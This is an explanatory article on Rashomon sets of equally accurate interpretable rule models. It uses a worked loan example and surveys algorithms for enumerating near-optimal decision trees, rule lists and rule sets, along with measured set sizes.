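# Many equally accurate rule models, and what they mean for trusting interpretable explanations

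## Rule models and what it means for many of them to be equally good

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories after training on past cases with known outcomes. A lender might train one on old loans to predict which new applicants will default. Some classifiers combine their inputs in ways that no person can follow. A rule model is a classifier written entirely as if-then conditions that a person can read. Advocates recommend rule models for decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment, where somebody may have to justify the outcome.

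On many tasks, a large number of rule models predict about equally well but rely on different conditions. Researchers call the set of all these near-best models the Rashomon set. Reading one of these models shows exactly how it works, but the training data may have given little or no reason to prefer it to the others.

### Trees, lists and sets

Suppose a lender has records of 100 past applicants, each with two yes/no features. Feature A is "missed a payment" and feature B is "account under two years old". The lender could predict default for anyone who has A or B or both, and repayment for everyone else.

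A decision tree expresses that policy through branches. It tests A first and sends applicants with A to an endpoint, called a leaf, that predicts "default". It then tests everyone else for B, with a "default" leaf for those who have it and a "repay" leaf for those who don't, so the tree has three leaves. A rule list checks the conditions in order and applies the first one that holds: if A, predict default; otherwise, if B, predict default; otherwise, predict repayment. A rule set consists of the two rules "A" and "B", in no particular order, and predicts default whenever at least one of them holds.

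Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, point out that every rule list is a one-sided decision tree, and that anyone can turn a tree into a list by writing out each path to a leaf as a rule. But a tree normally tests one feature at a time, while a single rule in a list can join several, such as "age over 70 and chest pain", an example from *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026). The policy "A and B" therefore takes one rule in a list but two tests in a tree. The form also affects which reason an applicant gets. For someone with both a missed payment and a young account, the list above stops at the missed payment. If its first two lines were swapped, it would stop at the young account, with no change in any prediction, whereas the rule set would show both reasons.

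### The objective and the tolerance

A rule model with hundreds of conditions is hardly easier to read than any other complicated program, so many training methods charge for size. The score that such a method minimises is its objective. For a decision tree it is

objective = (errors ÷ number of training cases) + λ × (number of leaves)

where λ (lambda) is the price of a leaf. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to pay for itself. A tree that this penalty keeps small is a sparse decision tree. For rule lists the penalty usually counts rules, and other choices are possible: Babbar and colleagues charge for branching instead, which pushes their trees towards the shape of a list. Small size is only a stand-in for readability. Rudin and colleagues themselves warn that people can resist a very simple account of something they know to be complicated.

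The model with the lowest objective is the best one. The Rashomon set contains that model and every other model of the same kind whose objective lies within a tolerance, ε (epsilon), of it. Two versions of the definition are in use. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, use a multiplicative one:

objective of the model ≤ (1 + ε) × best objective

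Setting ε to 0.02 then admits everything within 2% of the best score. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, use an additive one:

objective of the model ≤ best objective + ε

The additive tolerance equals the multiplicative tolerance times the best objective, so the same number gives a different threshold in each form. If the best objective is 0.28, a multiplicative tolerance of 0.05 puts the threshold at 0.294, and an additive tolerance of 0.05 puts it at 0.33. Some authors measure the objective in errors instead of fractions. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) multiplies λ by the number of cases, so with 100 applicants and λ = 0.01, each leaf adds as much to the objective as one wrong prediction.

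Analysts must choose ε themselves, because the mathematics does not fix it. Rudin and colleagues advise making it small enough that the loss has little or no practical significance, for instance much smaller than the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. Within that limit, they would make it as large as possible to leave more models to choose from. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) interprets the set differently, as the models that analysts might arrive at if they measured, cleaned or filtered the data differently, or picked other variables. On that reading, an overseer (an auditor, regulator, court, manager or clinician who must judge a system from what it is shown) who receives one model sees the result of one analyst's choices, and another competent analyst could have delivered a different model from the set.

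### The loan example worked through

The lender's 100 records break down as follows.

| Applicants with | Number | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| both A and B | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| only A | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| only B | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| neither | 40 | 8 | 32 |

In the two large groups, a sensible model predicts default for applicants with both features and repayment for applicants with neither. It is wrong about the 8 applicants with both features who repaid and the 8 with neither who defaulted. In each of the small groups, exactly half defaulted, so a model makes 5 errors there whatever it predicts. The rules "A", "B", "A and B" and "A or B" differ only in what they predict for the small groups, so each makes 8 + 8 + 5 + 5 = 26 errors, an error rate of 0.26.

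With λ = 0.01, the trees that express these rules score as follows.

| Tree | Predicts default for | Leaves | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| test A only | A | 2 | 0.28 |
| test B only | B | 2 | 0.28 |
| test A, then B if A holds | A and B | 3 | 0.29 |
| test B, then A if B holds | A and B | 3 | 0.29 |
| test A, then B if A fails | A or B | 3 | 0.29 |
| test B, then A if B fails | A or B | 3 | 0.29 |

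The best objective is 0.28. With a multiplicative tolerance of ε = 0.05, the threshold is 1.05 × 0.28 = 0.294, and all six trees are in the Rashomon set. A tree with a single leaf, which makes the same prediction for everybody, gets 50 applicants wrong and scores 0.51, so it falls outside the set. So does any tree with four leaves, which scores at least 0.30. "A" and "B" tie exactly, so the set would contain two models even with ε = 0. The difference between 0.28 and 0.29 is the penalty for one extra leaf, since the error counts are identical.

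The six trees, however, represent only four distinct functions. The two "A and B" trees run their tests in opposite orders but make the same prediction for every possible applicant, as do the two "A or B" trees. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) call this predictive equivalence in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, which opens with such a pair of "and" trees. They note that a practitioner would typically deploy only one of the two, although either order is equally justified. The order can still matter when data is missing. If an applicant's payment history is missing and the account is ten years old, B is false, so "A and B" must predict repayment. The tree that tests B first makes that prediction without needing the payment history, while the tree that tests A first cannot get past its first test.

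The count of six follows a convention of excluding trees with splits that don't affect any prediction. For example, a tree could test A, then test B among those with A, and predict default on both sides of the second split. This tree has three leaves and 26 errors, so it scores 0.29 and passes the threshold. Including the four such trees would raise the total to ten, but they would still represent only four functions. McTavish and colleagues report counts with and without these trivial redundancies, and the choice changes the totals considerably on real datasets, where a Rashomon set can hold thousands of trees or far more.

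Which models count as equally good also depends on the chosen kind of model, penalty and tolerance. If λ is raised to 0.02, the two-leaf trees score 0.30, the three-leaf trees score 0.32, and the threshold becomes 0.315, so only "A" and "B" qualify. If λ stays at 0.01 but the tolerance of 0.05 is treated as additive, the threshold is 0.33 and four-leaf trees qualify too. One of these tests A first, then tests B on both branches, but bases its prediction on B alone.

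For an applicant with both features, every model in the set predicts default, but the models differ in what the applicant would have to change to avoid that prediction. Under "A", the applicant needs a clean payment record, and waiting for the account to age does not help. Under "B", waiting is enough. Under "A and B", either change is enough, and under "A or B", the applicant needs both. This is explanation multiplicity, which means that equally good models give different explanations even when they make the same prediction. For the 20 applicants with only one of the features, the prediction itself depends on the model, which is predictive multiplicity. For example, "A" and "A or B" predict default for someone with a missed payment and an old account, while "B" and "A and B" do not.

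### Where the name comes from

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, wrote that a class of functions often contains many different descriptions of the data with about the same minimum error rate. He named this the Rashomon Effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*. As Breiman retells the film, four people witness an incident in which one person dies. In court they report the same facts, which correspond to the data, but tell very different stories of what happened, which correspond to the models.

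Breiman's simplest example was an analyst choosing the best five of 30 variables for a regression. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five, and generally many of them fit within 1% of the best. Breiman illustrated this with three possible equations whose errors were that close. Only one variable appears in more than one equation, so each suggests a different account of what matters. Breiman found the same problem in experiments with decision trees, where removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. The statisticians McCullagh and Nelder, whom Breiman quoted, had already written in 1989 that data often support several models almost equally.

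Breiman criticized the habit of fitting a model, checking that it fits, and then treating it as a description of how nature works. Two statisticians could do this with the same data, both pass the standard checks, and reach different conclusions. Breiman argued that such conclusions are about the model's mechanism rather than nature's. He proposed putting predictive accuracy first, even when that makes models harder to read. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction, and gave random forests, which take a vote among many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

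The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts the effect but draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the existence of many good models is a reason to use readable ones. Rudin argues that Breiman judged all decision trees by the ones found by a single 1984 algorithm, which built trees by rules of thumb without optimising any overall objective. More importantly, Rudin argues, if a task has many good models, some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin limits this argument to noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, as with loans or re-offending, and does not extend it to tasks like recognising a chair in a photograph.

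### The case for models that explain themselves

That argument supports a position that Rudin (2018) had set out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret. People commonly try to make a black box acceptable by building a second, simpler model that imitates it and presenting the imitation as an explanation. Rudin objects that if the imitation matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box, so the imitation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%. Even when the outputs agree, the imitation can reach them from different factors.

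Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict re-offending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the linear model would give a false explanation of COMPAS's scores even where it predicted them correctly.

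A rule model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from the model. Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules found by a training method called CORELS. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list needs far fewer inputs, so a clerk has fewer chances to mistype one. A judge can also easily see that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and can allow for that. Rudin even raises the idea of banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well.

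This is a strong argument about faithfulness, but its scope is narrower than it may first appear. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an understanding of how a model works, not how the world works. Rudin and colleagues add that interpretable models do not create trust, but "permit a decision of trust". Neither statement implies that the reasons in a readable model are the only ones the data support. Rudin, who co-authored much of the work on computing Rashomon sets, made this point in an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, saying that a variable that is important in one good model may be unimportant in another.

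In the loan example, a lender who deploys "A" can truthfully tell a rejected applicant that the missed payment decided the outcome. But the 100 records give no reason to prefer that rule to "B", which does not use the missed payment. Neither reading the model more closely nor checking its accuracy will help choose between the rules. In *Predictive Models Are Never Clean*, a rereading of Breiman after 25 years, Recht (2026) argues that people want more from models than predictions, that accurate predictions are not the same as understanding, and that ruling out rival explanations takes new data. Here the lender would need data on many more applicants with exactly one of the two features.

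An overseer usually has to judge the model before such data exist. A readable model still lets an auditor check every condition in it, which a black box does not. But if another model would have performed as well for different reasons, it is unclear how much even a perfectly faithful explanation is worth.

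## How all the near-optimal trees, rule lists and rule sets are found

In the loan example, a short table was enough to check for other good models, because two yes/no features allow very few trees. Real datasets often have dozens or hundreds of features, which allow more trees than any computer could score. But since 2022, researchers have published methods that list all or nearly all of the Rashomon set for some real datasets. Each method saves work by ruling out large groups of models without building them.

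### How many trees there are

Let T(d, p) be the number of decision trees of depth at most d, meaning at most d tests on any path, when p yes/no features are available. A tree of depth 0 is a single leaf, which predicts the commoner outcome among the cases that reach it, so T(0, p) = 1. A deeper tree is either a single leaf or a test at the top with a smaller tree on each side. There are p choices for the top test. Each smaller tree has one level fewer to work with and one feature fewer, since repeating a test on the same path achieves nothing. The choice on the left is independent of the choice on the right, so the two numbers multiply:

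T(d, p) = 1 + p × T(d − 1, p − 1)²

For the loan example, this gives T(2, 2) = 1 + 2 × 2² = 9. One of the nine trees is a single leaf, two have two leaves, four have three leaves, and two have four leaves. Six of the nine are in the Rashomon set.

For trees of depth at most 4 on 20 features, the formula builds up as follows.

| Depth allowed | Features available | Number of trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 |
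| 1 | 17 | 1 + 17 × 1² = 18 |
| 2 | 18 | 1 + 18 × 18² = 5,833 |
| 3 | 19 | 1 + 19 × 5,833² = 646,453,892 |
| 4 | 20 | about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ |

The last figure matches the one Heile and colleagues quote from *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019). A computer that scored a billion trees a second would need about 265 years to score them all. Because of the squaring, adding one level and one feature raises the total to about 1.5 × 10³⁹. Even finding the single best tree is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every dataset.

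### Ruling out trees without building them

Xin and colleagues wrote TreeFARMS, the first program to list the complete Rashomon set of sparse decision trees on real datasets. It starts by running an existing solver, GOSDT, to find the lowest objective any tree achieves. That objective and the tolerance determine the threshold, which is 0.294 in the loan example. TreeFARMS then runs a modified version of GOSDT's search. The original lowers its cutoff whenever it finds a better tree, because it is searching only for the best one, but TreeFARMS keeps the cutoff at the threshold. It also turns off two of GOSDT's shortcuts, which are safe in a search for the best tree but could discard near-best ones.

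TreeFARMS grows trees from the top. For each partial tree, it computes a lower bound, a score that no completed version of the tree can go below. If the lower bound is above the threshold, TreeFARMS discards the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it.

Suppose the search has tested A, and then B among the applicants with A. It has settled the two resulting leaves, which contain 8 + 5 = 13 errors, but has not decided what to do with the 50 applicants without A. The tree has three leaves so far. If it made no errors on those 50 applicants, it would score 0.13 + 0.03 = 0.16, so this simple bound does not discard any trees here.

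A tighter bound uses the fact that applicants with identical features must get the same prediction. Among the 10 applicants with only B, any prediction is wrong five times, and among the 40 with neither feature, any prediction is wrong at least eight times. Those 13 unavoidable errors raise the bound to 0.29, which is still within the threshold. But splitting the remaining 50 applicants would add a fourth leaf, and the 0.01 penalty for that leaf would bring the score to at least 0.30, which is outside the threshold. TreeFARMS therefore keeps the three-leaf tree and never builds the four-leaf one. This comparison rules out only one tree, but on a dataset with many features, a single comparison of this kind can rule out a very large number.

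TreeFARMS also reuses its work. The 40 applicants with both A and B form the same group whether a tree tests A or B first, so the program finds the good subtrees for that group only once.

TreeFARMS also saves memory by storing subtrees with the same objective value under a single entry. Errors are whole numbers, so a dataset with a few thousand cases allows only a few thousand different values, while the Rashomon set may contain billions of trees. If 1,000 subtrees on the left of a split share one value and 1,000 on the right share another, one pair of entries represents a million trees. When a set is still too large to write out, the program can draw trees from it at random with equal probability. Xin and colleagues needed this for COMPAS with λ = 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, which produced 10¹² trees.

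A complete list supports guarantees that a partial one cannot. Xin and colleagues proved, for example, that if somebody removes K of the n training cases, the best tree for the remaining cases is still in the original set as long as

ε ≥ 2K ÷ (n × best objective)

Removing one applicant from the loan data makes the right-hand side 2 ÷ 28, or just over 0.07. The lender's tolerance of 0.05 is too small for this guarantee, although the best tree may still be in the set. They also showed how wide the tolerance must be for the set to contain every near-best tree under balanced accuracy and the F1 score, two measures that suit rare outcomes better than plain accuracy.

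### Why retraining finds so little

A simpler approach is to train a model many times on random subsamples of the data and collect the different trees that result. Breiman showed that competing trees exist by making small changes to the training data, but retraining is a very poor way to find all of them.

Xin and colleagues tested four versions of the idea. Three trained trees on many subsets of the data, using random forests, the CART algorithm and GOSDT. The fourth used BART, a Bayesian method that samples trees according to how plausible they are given the data. On Monk2, a standard benchmark dataset, BART found 488 distinct trees in 46 seconds and the other three methods found around 20,000, whereas TreeFARMS found 10⁸. Most of the trees from all four methods were not good enough for the Rashomon set, and many runs returned a tree that an earlier run had found.

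Using a different method, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, also found this gap for regression trees, which predict a number instead of a category. Within a one-minute limit, repeated training found orders of magnitude fewer near-optimal trees than direct enumeration, even when the training used an optimal solver.

If a developer tests a model's stability by retraining it a few hundred times and keeps getting similar trees, that shows how the training algorithm behaves on slightly different data. Millions of other trees may still fit equally well without ever being the best tree for any subsample.

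### Listing the best trees first

TreeFARMS requires the analyst to choose the tolerance in advance. If the tolerance is too small, the set contains few trees, and if it is too large, the program may have to produce billions. The trees also come out in no particular order, so a run that stops early may have missed the best ones.

SORTD, a program by Arslan and colleagues, lists trees in order, starting with the best score. At each split, it keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side and combines them only as needed. In their example, where lower is better, the two best subtrees on the left score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best on the right score 0.10 and 0.32. The best combination scores 0.20. The next best replaces one of these subtrees with the second best on its side, giving either 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42 or 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. SORTD outputs the tree scoring 0.42 and keeps the one scoring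 0.50 in a queue. It finds the third-best subtree on either side only when needed. An analyst can therefore ask for the best 1,000 trees without guessing which tolerance would produce that many.

SORTD also has a fast routine for the bottom two levels of a tree, where most of the computation happens. It counts how often each feature and each pair of features occurs among the cases with each outcome, and gets the other counts by subtraction. In the loan data, 37 defaulters have A and 32 have both A and B, so 5 have A but not B. The routine can score every two-level tree from these counts without splitting the data again.

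On 30 benchmark datasets, with up to a million trees per set, SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and used as little as a tenth of the memory. Most SORTD runs took under 10 seconds, even at depth 5, where TreeFARMS often hit the five-minute limit. Arslan and colleagues acknowledge that exact enumeration still becomes intractable with deeper trees, larger datasets or larger target sets.

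### Giving up completeness for speed

TreeFARMS and SORTD discard a partial tree only after proving that it can't be extended to a near-optimal tree. Because their bounds are optimistic, they can spend a long time on partial trees that they later discard. In the worst case, the time per listed tree grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

*Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) introduced an approximate method, RESPLIT. It first looks for promising upper parts of trees, judging each by how well a greedy algorithm could finish it. (A greedy algorithm picks the split that looks best at each step and never revises it.) RESPLIT then runs TreeFARMS below each unfinished leaf to find many shallow subtrees. This allows deeper trees and more features, but when Heile and colleagues tested RESPLIT on two large datasets, Churn and Electricity, none of the trees it returned belonged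 to the Rashomon set.

Heile and colleagues' program, PRAXIS, replaces the optimistic bound with a quick estimate. For each possible split, a fast routine builds one reasonably good tree on either side and adds up the two scores. The routine tries each feature in turn, completing the tree greedily each time, then keeps the feature with the best result and repeats the process further down. If the total exceeds the threshold, PRAXIS drops the split. Otherwise, exploring the split is certain to yield at least one tree in the Rashomon set, because the routine has already found one. The work for each tree in the set is therefore polynomial, growing at most in proportion to the number of cases, the cube of the number of features and the cube of the depth.

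The table gives some of the running times Heile and colleagues measured for trees of depth at most 5, with λ = 0.02 and a tolerance of 3%. A dash means the program needed more than 90 hours or more than 200 GB of memory.

| Dataset | Cases | Yes/no features | PRAXIS | RESPLIT | SORTD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 s | 12 s | 7 s | 65 s |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 s | 49 s | 683 s | 553 s |
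| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 s | 43 min | 34.4 h | – |
| Madeline | 3,140 | 451 | 50 min | 37 h | – | – |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 min | – | – | – |

On the Churn dataset, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and SORTD took nearly 35 hours. TreeFARMS finished on only four of the 24 datasets in the paper's main table, but it was faster than SORTD on three of those four.

### What an approximate search can miss

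PRAXIS guarantees that every tree it returns is within the threshold, because it computes each tree's score, but it may miss other trees that qualify. Suppose the threshold is 100, counting each leaf's penalty in errors, and the best possible subtrees after some split score 45 and 50. Together they make a tree that scores 95, which belongs in the set. But if the best subtrees the quick routine finds score 49 and 53, their total of 102 is over the threshold, so PRAXIS drops the split and misses every qualifying tree that starts with it.

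PRAXIS first gives the left side of a split the budget left after subtracting the estimate for the right side. If it then finds a better subtree on the right, it adds the saving to the left side's budget and searches the left again. This can recover some splits lower in the tree that the tighter budget had excluded. An analyst can also start with a looser threshold and filter the results afterwards, though the run takes longer.

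In practice, PRAXIS missed little of the full set. Heile and colleagues measured its recall, the share of the full set that it found, on 22 datasets where an exact method could supply that set. They averaged recall over five resampled versions of each dataset. The lowest average was 0.984, and most were 1.000. They conclude that the missing models are unlikely to change analyses based on the set.

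That seems right for averages over the set, but claims about extremes are more easily wrong. For example, "no near-optimal tree ignores this feature" is false if even one missing tree ignores it. PRAXIS misses trees whose subtrees its quick routine has trouble finding, so the missing trees are not a random sample. On a dataset like Higgs, no exact method finishes, so recall can't be measured against the full set.

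### Where to cut a continuous feature

All these programs require yes/no features, so before the search starts, an analyst has to turn a quantity such as age into questions like "age 30 or under?". A tree that splits age at 27 cannot appear in the results unless the analyst included that cut. Including every possible cut can create thousands of features.

*ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) gives the first exact method that works directly with continuous features. It uses the fact that neighbouring cuts send most cases the same way. Suppose the best tree with a particular cut scores 85 and the threshold is 75. If moving the cut makes eight cases switch sides, it can remove at most eight errors. The score would still be at least 77, so the program can skip the new cut. If 12 cases switch sides, the score could fall to 73, so the program has to check the new cut.

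Exact enumeration was feasible on many datasets. For harder ones, the paper offers approximate versions with a median speedup of 270 times, and another version that starts with a few cuts and adds more. The experiments showed that coarse cuts can hide many good trees, some important features and some of the disagreement between models. A Rashomon set from the earlier programs is therefore complete only for the cuts the analyst supplied and the chosen depth, penalty and tolerance.

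### Rule lists

*Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (Mata, Kanamori and Arimura, 2022) extends CORELS, the method that produced the three-rule list for predicting re-offending. Its program, CorelsEnum, starts with an empty list and adds rules one at a time, taking their conditions from a ready-made set. Earlier rules take precedence, so later rules cannot undo their mistakes. Once those mistakes alone exceed the threshold, the program abandons the list and all its extensions. It holds only the current list in memory, so its memory use does not grow with the number of lists it finds.

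CorelsEnum also uses symmetry to save work. Swapping neighbouring rules that make the same prediction doesn't change the list's predictions, so the program keeps only one order. But as the loan example showed, the order can determine which reason an applicant gets, so keeping only one order hides some explanation multiplicity.

On COMPAS, with 64 conditions and lists of at most three rules (counting the final "otherwise"), the program found 23,354 lists in 1,058 seconds. An earlier method, which repeatedly ran CORELS with some conditions removed, had found 40 when it stopped after 6,021 seconds. The larger count overstates the number of good models, because its tolerance of 15 percentage points is loose enough to admit a list that predicts "no" for everybody.

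Mata and colleagues tested only this dataset and left lists of four or more rules to future work. Each extra rule multiplies the number of candidates by 128, because there are 64 conditions and two possible predictions. At the same speed, searching lists of four rules would take about a day and a half.

### Rule sets

The rules in a rule set have no order, so rule sets lack some of the structure that helps to prune lists and trees. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis, 2024) starts from candidate rules that another algorithm extracted from the data, usually the 50 that cover the most cases. Those 50 rules can be combined into about 10¹⁵ rule sets.

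The exact program BBenum relies on the fact that adding rules to a rule set can catch people it missed but cannot remove a false alarm. The error from the current false alarms, plus the penalty for the current rules, is therefore a lower bound on the score of any rule set that contains those rules. In the loan example, the rule "A" flags 13 applicants who repaid, so no rule set that contains it can score below 0.13 + 0.01 = 0.14.

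With 30 candidate rules, a search without this kind of pruning took more than eight hours on each of three datasets and did not finish within 12 hours on COMPAS. BBenum took less than a tenth of a second on all four. Its scalability depends mainly on the threshold, since even a slight increase makes the Rashomon set grow exponentially. With a tight threshold, BBenum was often faster than ApproxCount, one of the researchers' two estimation methods, even as the number of candidate rules rose towards 110.

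For looser thresholds, Ciaperoni and colleagues estimate the size of the set instead of listing it. ApproxCount imposes random conditions, such as "the number of rules chosen from this random group must be even". Each condition removes about half of the rule sets. Once few enough remain, the program lists them and doubles the count for each condition it imposed. It repeats this with new conditions and takes the median estimate. On a credit dataset the estimate was 2,810 and the true number was 2,807. A faster and rougher method, BBsts, gave 2,465.

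Similar techniques draw a nearly uniform random sample of the set of near-optimal models, which is enough for many purposes. For trees, *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) describes a solver that checks decisions against the set without listing the trees in it.

### Falling trees

In some settings, a useful model must also put the most urgent cases first. In a falling tree, as Babbar and colleagues define it, whenever one branch of a test ends in a leaf and the other leads to more tests, the leaf's risk is at least as high as that of any leaf on the other branch. A clinician who works down the tree therefore reaches the high-risk patients early.

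In the loan example, four of the lender's six trees satisfy this requirement. One is the tree for "A or B" that tests A first. Its leaf for applicants with A has a default rate of 74%, and the leaves further down have rates of 50% and 20%, so the tree is falling. The two trees for "A and B" fail. In the one that tests A first, the leaf for applicants without A has a default rate of 26%, but a leaf further down has a rate of 80%.

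The GRAVITree program uses the requirement to prune its search. If a split would create a group with a higher average risk than the last leaf above it, some leaf within that group must also exceed that risk, so the program can reject the split immediately. The requirement also complicates the search. In an ordinary tree, the two sides of a split are separate problems, and any good left subtree can go with any good right subtree. Under the requirement, a leaf on one side limits the risk allowed on the other, so GRAVITree has to filter the combinations.

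Babbar and colleagues ran GRAVITree on 21 datasets. In their main comparisons, they limited trees to depth 5 and required each leaf to hold at least 5% of the cases. The search needs such limits because it penalizes branching, so a long chain of tests that never branches would otherwise incur no penalty. The average number of trees in a set ranged from one on several datasets to about 1,250 on COMPAS. To save time, GRAVITree reuses earlier results when two risk caps are close but not identical. It can therefore miss some qualifying trees, but every tree it returns satisfies the falling requirement.

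## How many near-optimal models real tasks have, and why

Measured Rashomon sets range from a single tree to about a trillion. Much of that variation comes from the penalty, the tolerance and the permitted depth, so a count means little without these settings.

### Measured counts

The table gives counts of sparse decision trees. The rows without a depth limit come from Xin and colleagues, and most of their counts are the running time multiplied by the number of trees found per second, then rounded. The row with a depth limit of 4 comes from Arslan and colleagues, and the row with a limit of 3 comes from the 2025 paper by McTavish and colleagues. The coupon datasets record whether drivers would accept a coupon for a bar, café or restaurant.

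| Dataset | Cases | λ | ε | Depth limit | Trees in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 435 | 0.01 | 0.15 | – | 1 |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 0.01 | 0.02 (additive) | 3 | 12,800 |
| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 0.005 | 0.10 | – | 21,000 |
| FICO credit risk | 10,459 | 0.01 | 0.10 | – | 81,000 |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 0.01 | 0.10 | – | 265,000 |
| Monk2 | 169 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 4 | at least 1 million |
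| Bar coupons | 1,913 | 0.01 | 0.10 | – | 5 million |
| Coffee house coupons | 3,816 | 0.01 | 0.10 | – | 12 million |
| Cheap restaurant coupons | 2,653 | 0.005 | 0.10 | – | 29 million |
| Monk2 | 169 | 0.01 | 0.10 | – | 106 million |
| Expensive restaurant coupons | 1,417 | 0.01 | 0.10 | – | 440 million |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 0.005 | 0.15 | – | about 10¹² |

Halving the leaf penalty and raising the tolerance from 10% to 15% multiplies the number of near-optimal trees for COMPAS by about four million. A depth limit reduces the number. Without one, Monk2 has 106 million trees at a tolerance of 0.10, but Arslan and colleagues needed a tolerance of 0.12 to reach a million trees of depth 4.

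Large sets also occur on datasets too big for the exact programs. On Churn and Electricity, Heile and colleagues found more than a million trees of depth at most 5 that beat the best tree from RESPLIT, the rival approximate method.

Counts for other rule models are scarcer. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) observe that the programs for rule lists and rule sets scale poorly as the tolerance, the number of candidate rules or the permitted number of rules grows. The previous section's counts for rule lists, rule sets and falling trees are smaller than most in the table, but those searches covered a narrower range of models, so the counts don't show that lists or sets have fewer good alternatives.

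### How fast the count grows with the tolerance

Arslan and colleagues also found the smallest tolerance at which the set of near-optimal models reaches a given size. The table shows five of their ten datasets, with λ = 0.01 and a depth limit of 4. Tolerances are multiplicative and rounded to two decimals.

| Dataset | 10 trees | 1,000 trees | 100,000 trees | 1 million trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
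| SPECT (heart scans) | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Monk2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Bank | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Mouse | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Hypothyroid | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

On Monk2 and SPECT, the number of trees grows roughly tenfold with each extra two or three percentage points of tolerance. A tolerance of 0.16 allows about ten trees on the hypothyroid data but more than a million on SPECT.

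Part of the difference probably arises because the tolerance is a percentage of the best objective. Suppose the best objective on an easy dataset is 0.065. A tolerance of 10% then allows an increase of 0.0065, which is less than the 0.01 penalty for one leaf, so a tree with an extra leaf can qualify only if the leaf also removes some errors. If the best objective is 0.36, the same 10% allows an increase of 0.036, enough for three extra leaves that remove no errors. This may also explain why the congressional votes dataset produced a single tree even at 15%. In the version Arslan and colleagues used, the set reached ten trees only at a tolerance of 0.16.

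### The Rashomon ratio

A raw count leaves out how many models were available in the first place. The Rashomon ratio supplies that comparison:

Rashomon ratio = models in the Rashomon set ÷ all models of that kind

In the loan example, six of the nine possible trees are in the set, so the ratio is two thirds. With λ = 0.02, only two trees qualify, and the ratio falls to two ninths.

Real ratios are far smaller. Monk2 has 11 yes/no features, so the formula from the previous section gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ trees of depth at most 4, and a million trees are about three billionths of these. SPECT has 22 features and about 4 × 10¹⁹ such trees, so a million are one in 40 trillion. Heile and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which even large Rashomon sets, with a tolerance of five percentage points, made up only 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent of the trees considered.

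Such a small share can still contain an enormous number of trees. There are about 5 × 10⁷⁹ trees of depth at most 6 on 22 features, so a set making up 10⁻³⁷ percent of them would contain about 5 × 10⁴⁰. A tree picked at random would almost certainly be bad, even though there would be too many good ones for anyone to read.

Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr introduced the ratio in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) as a measure of how simple a learning problem is. Their experiments support Rudin's argument, described earlier, that a task with many good models probably has some simple ones. On datasets with large Rashomon sets, most machine learning methods performed about equally well, and accurate, simple models existed. This suggests that an analyst can run several standard methods first, and if they all reach a similar accuracy without overfitting,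 a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

The ratio is useful for comparing classes of models on the same dataset, but it is less reliable for comparing datasets, because its denominator depends on how the analyst prepared the data. Xin and colleagues described each person in COMPAS with 12 yes/no features, and Heile and colleagues used 44. That difference raises the number of trees of depth at most 4 from about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁴. Much of this billionfold increase can come from splitting the same few facts into finer yes/no features.

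A related measure, the pattern ratio, counts patterns of predictions instead of models. A pattern is the full list of predictions a model makes on the dataset, so models that agree on every case share one pattern. The lender's data contain four groups of applicants, which allow 16 patterns. Four of these have the minimum of 26 errors, so the pattern ratio is one quarter.

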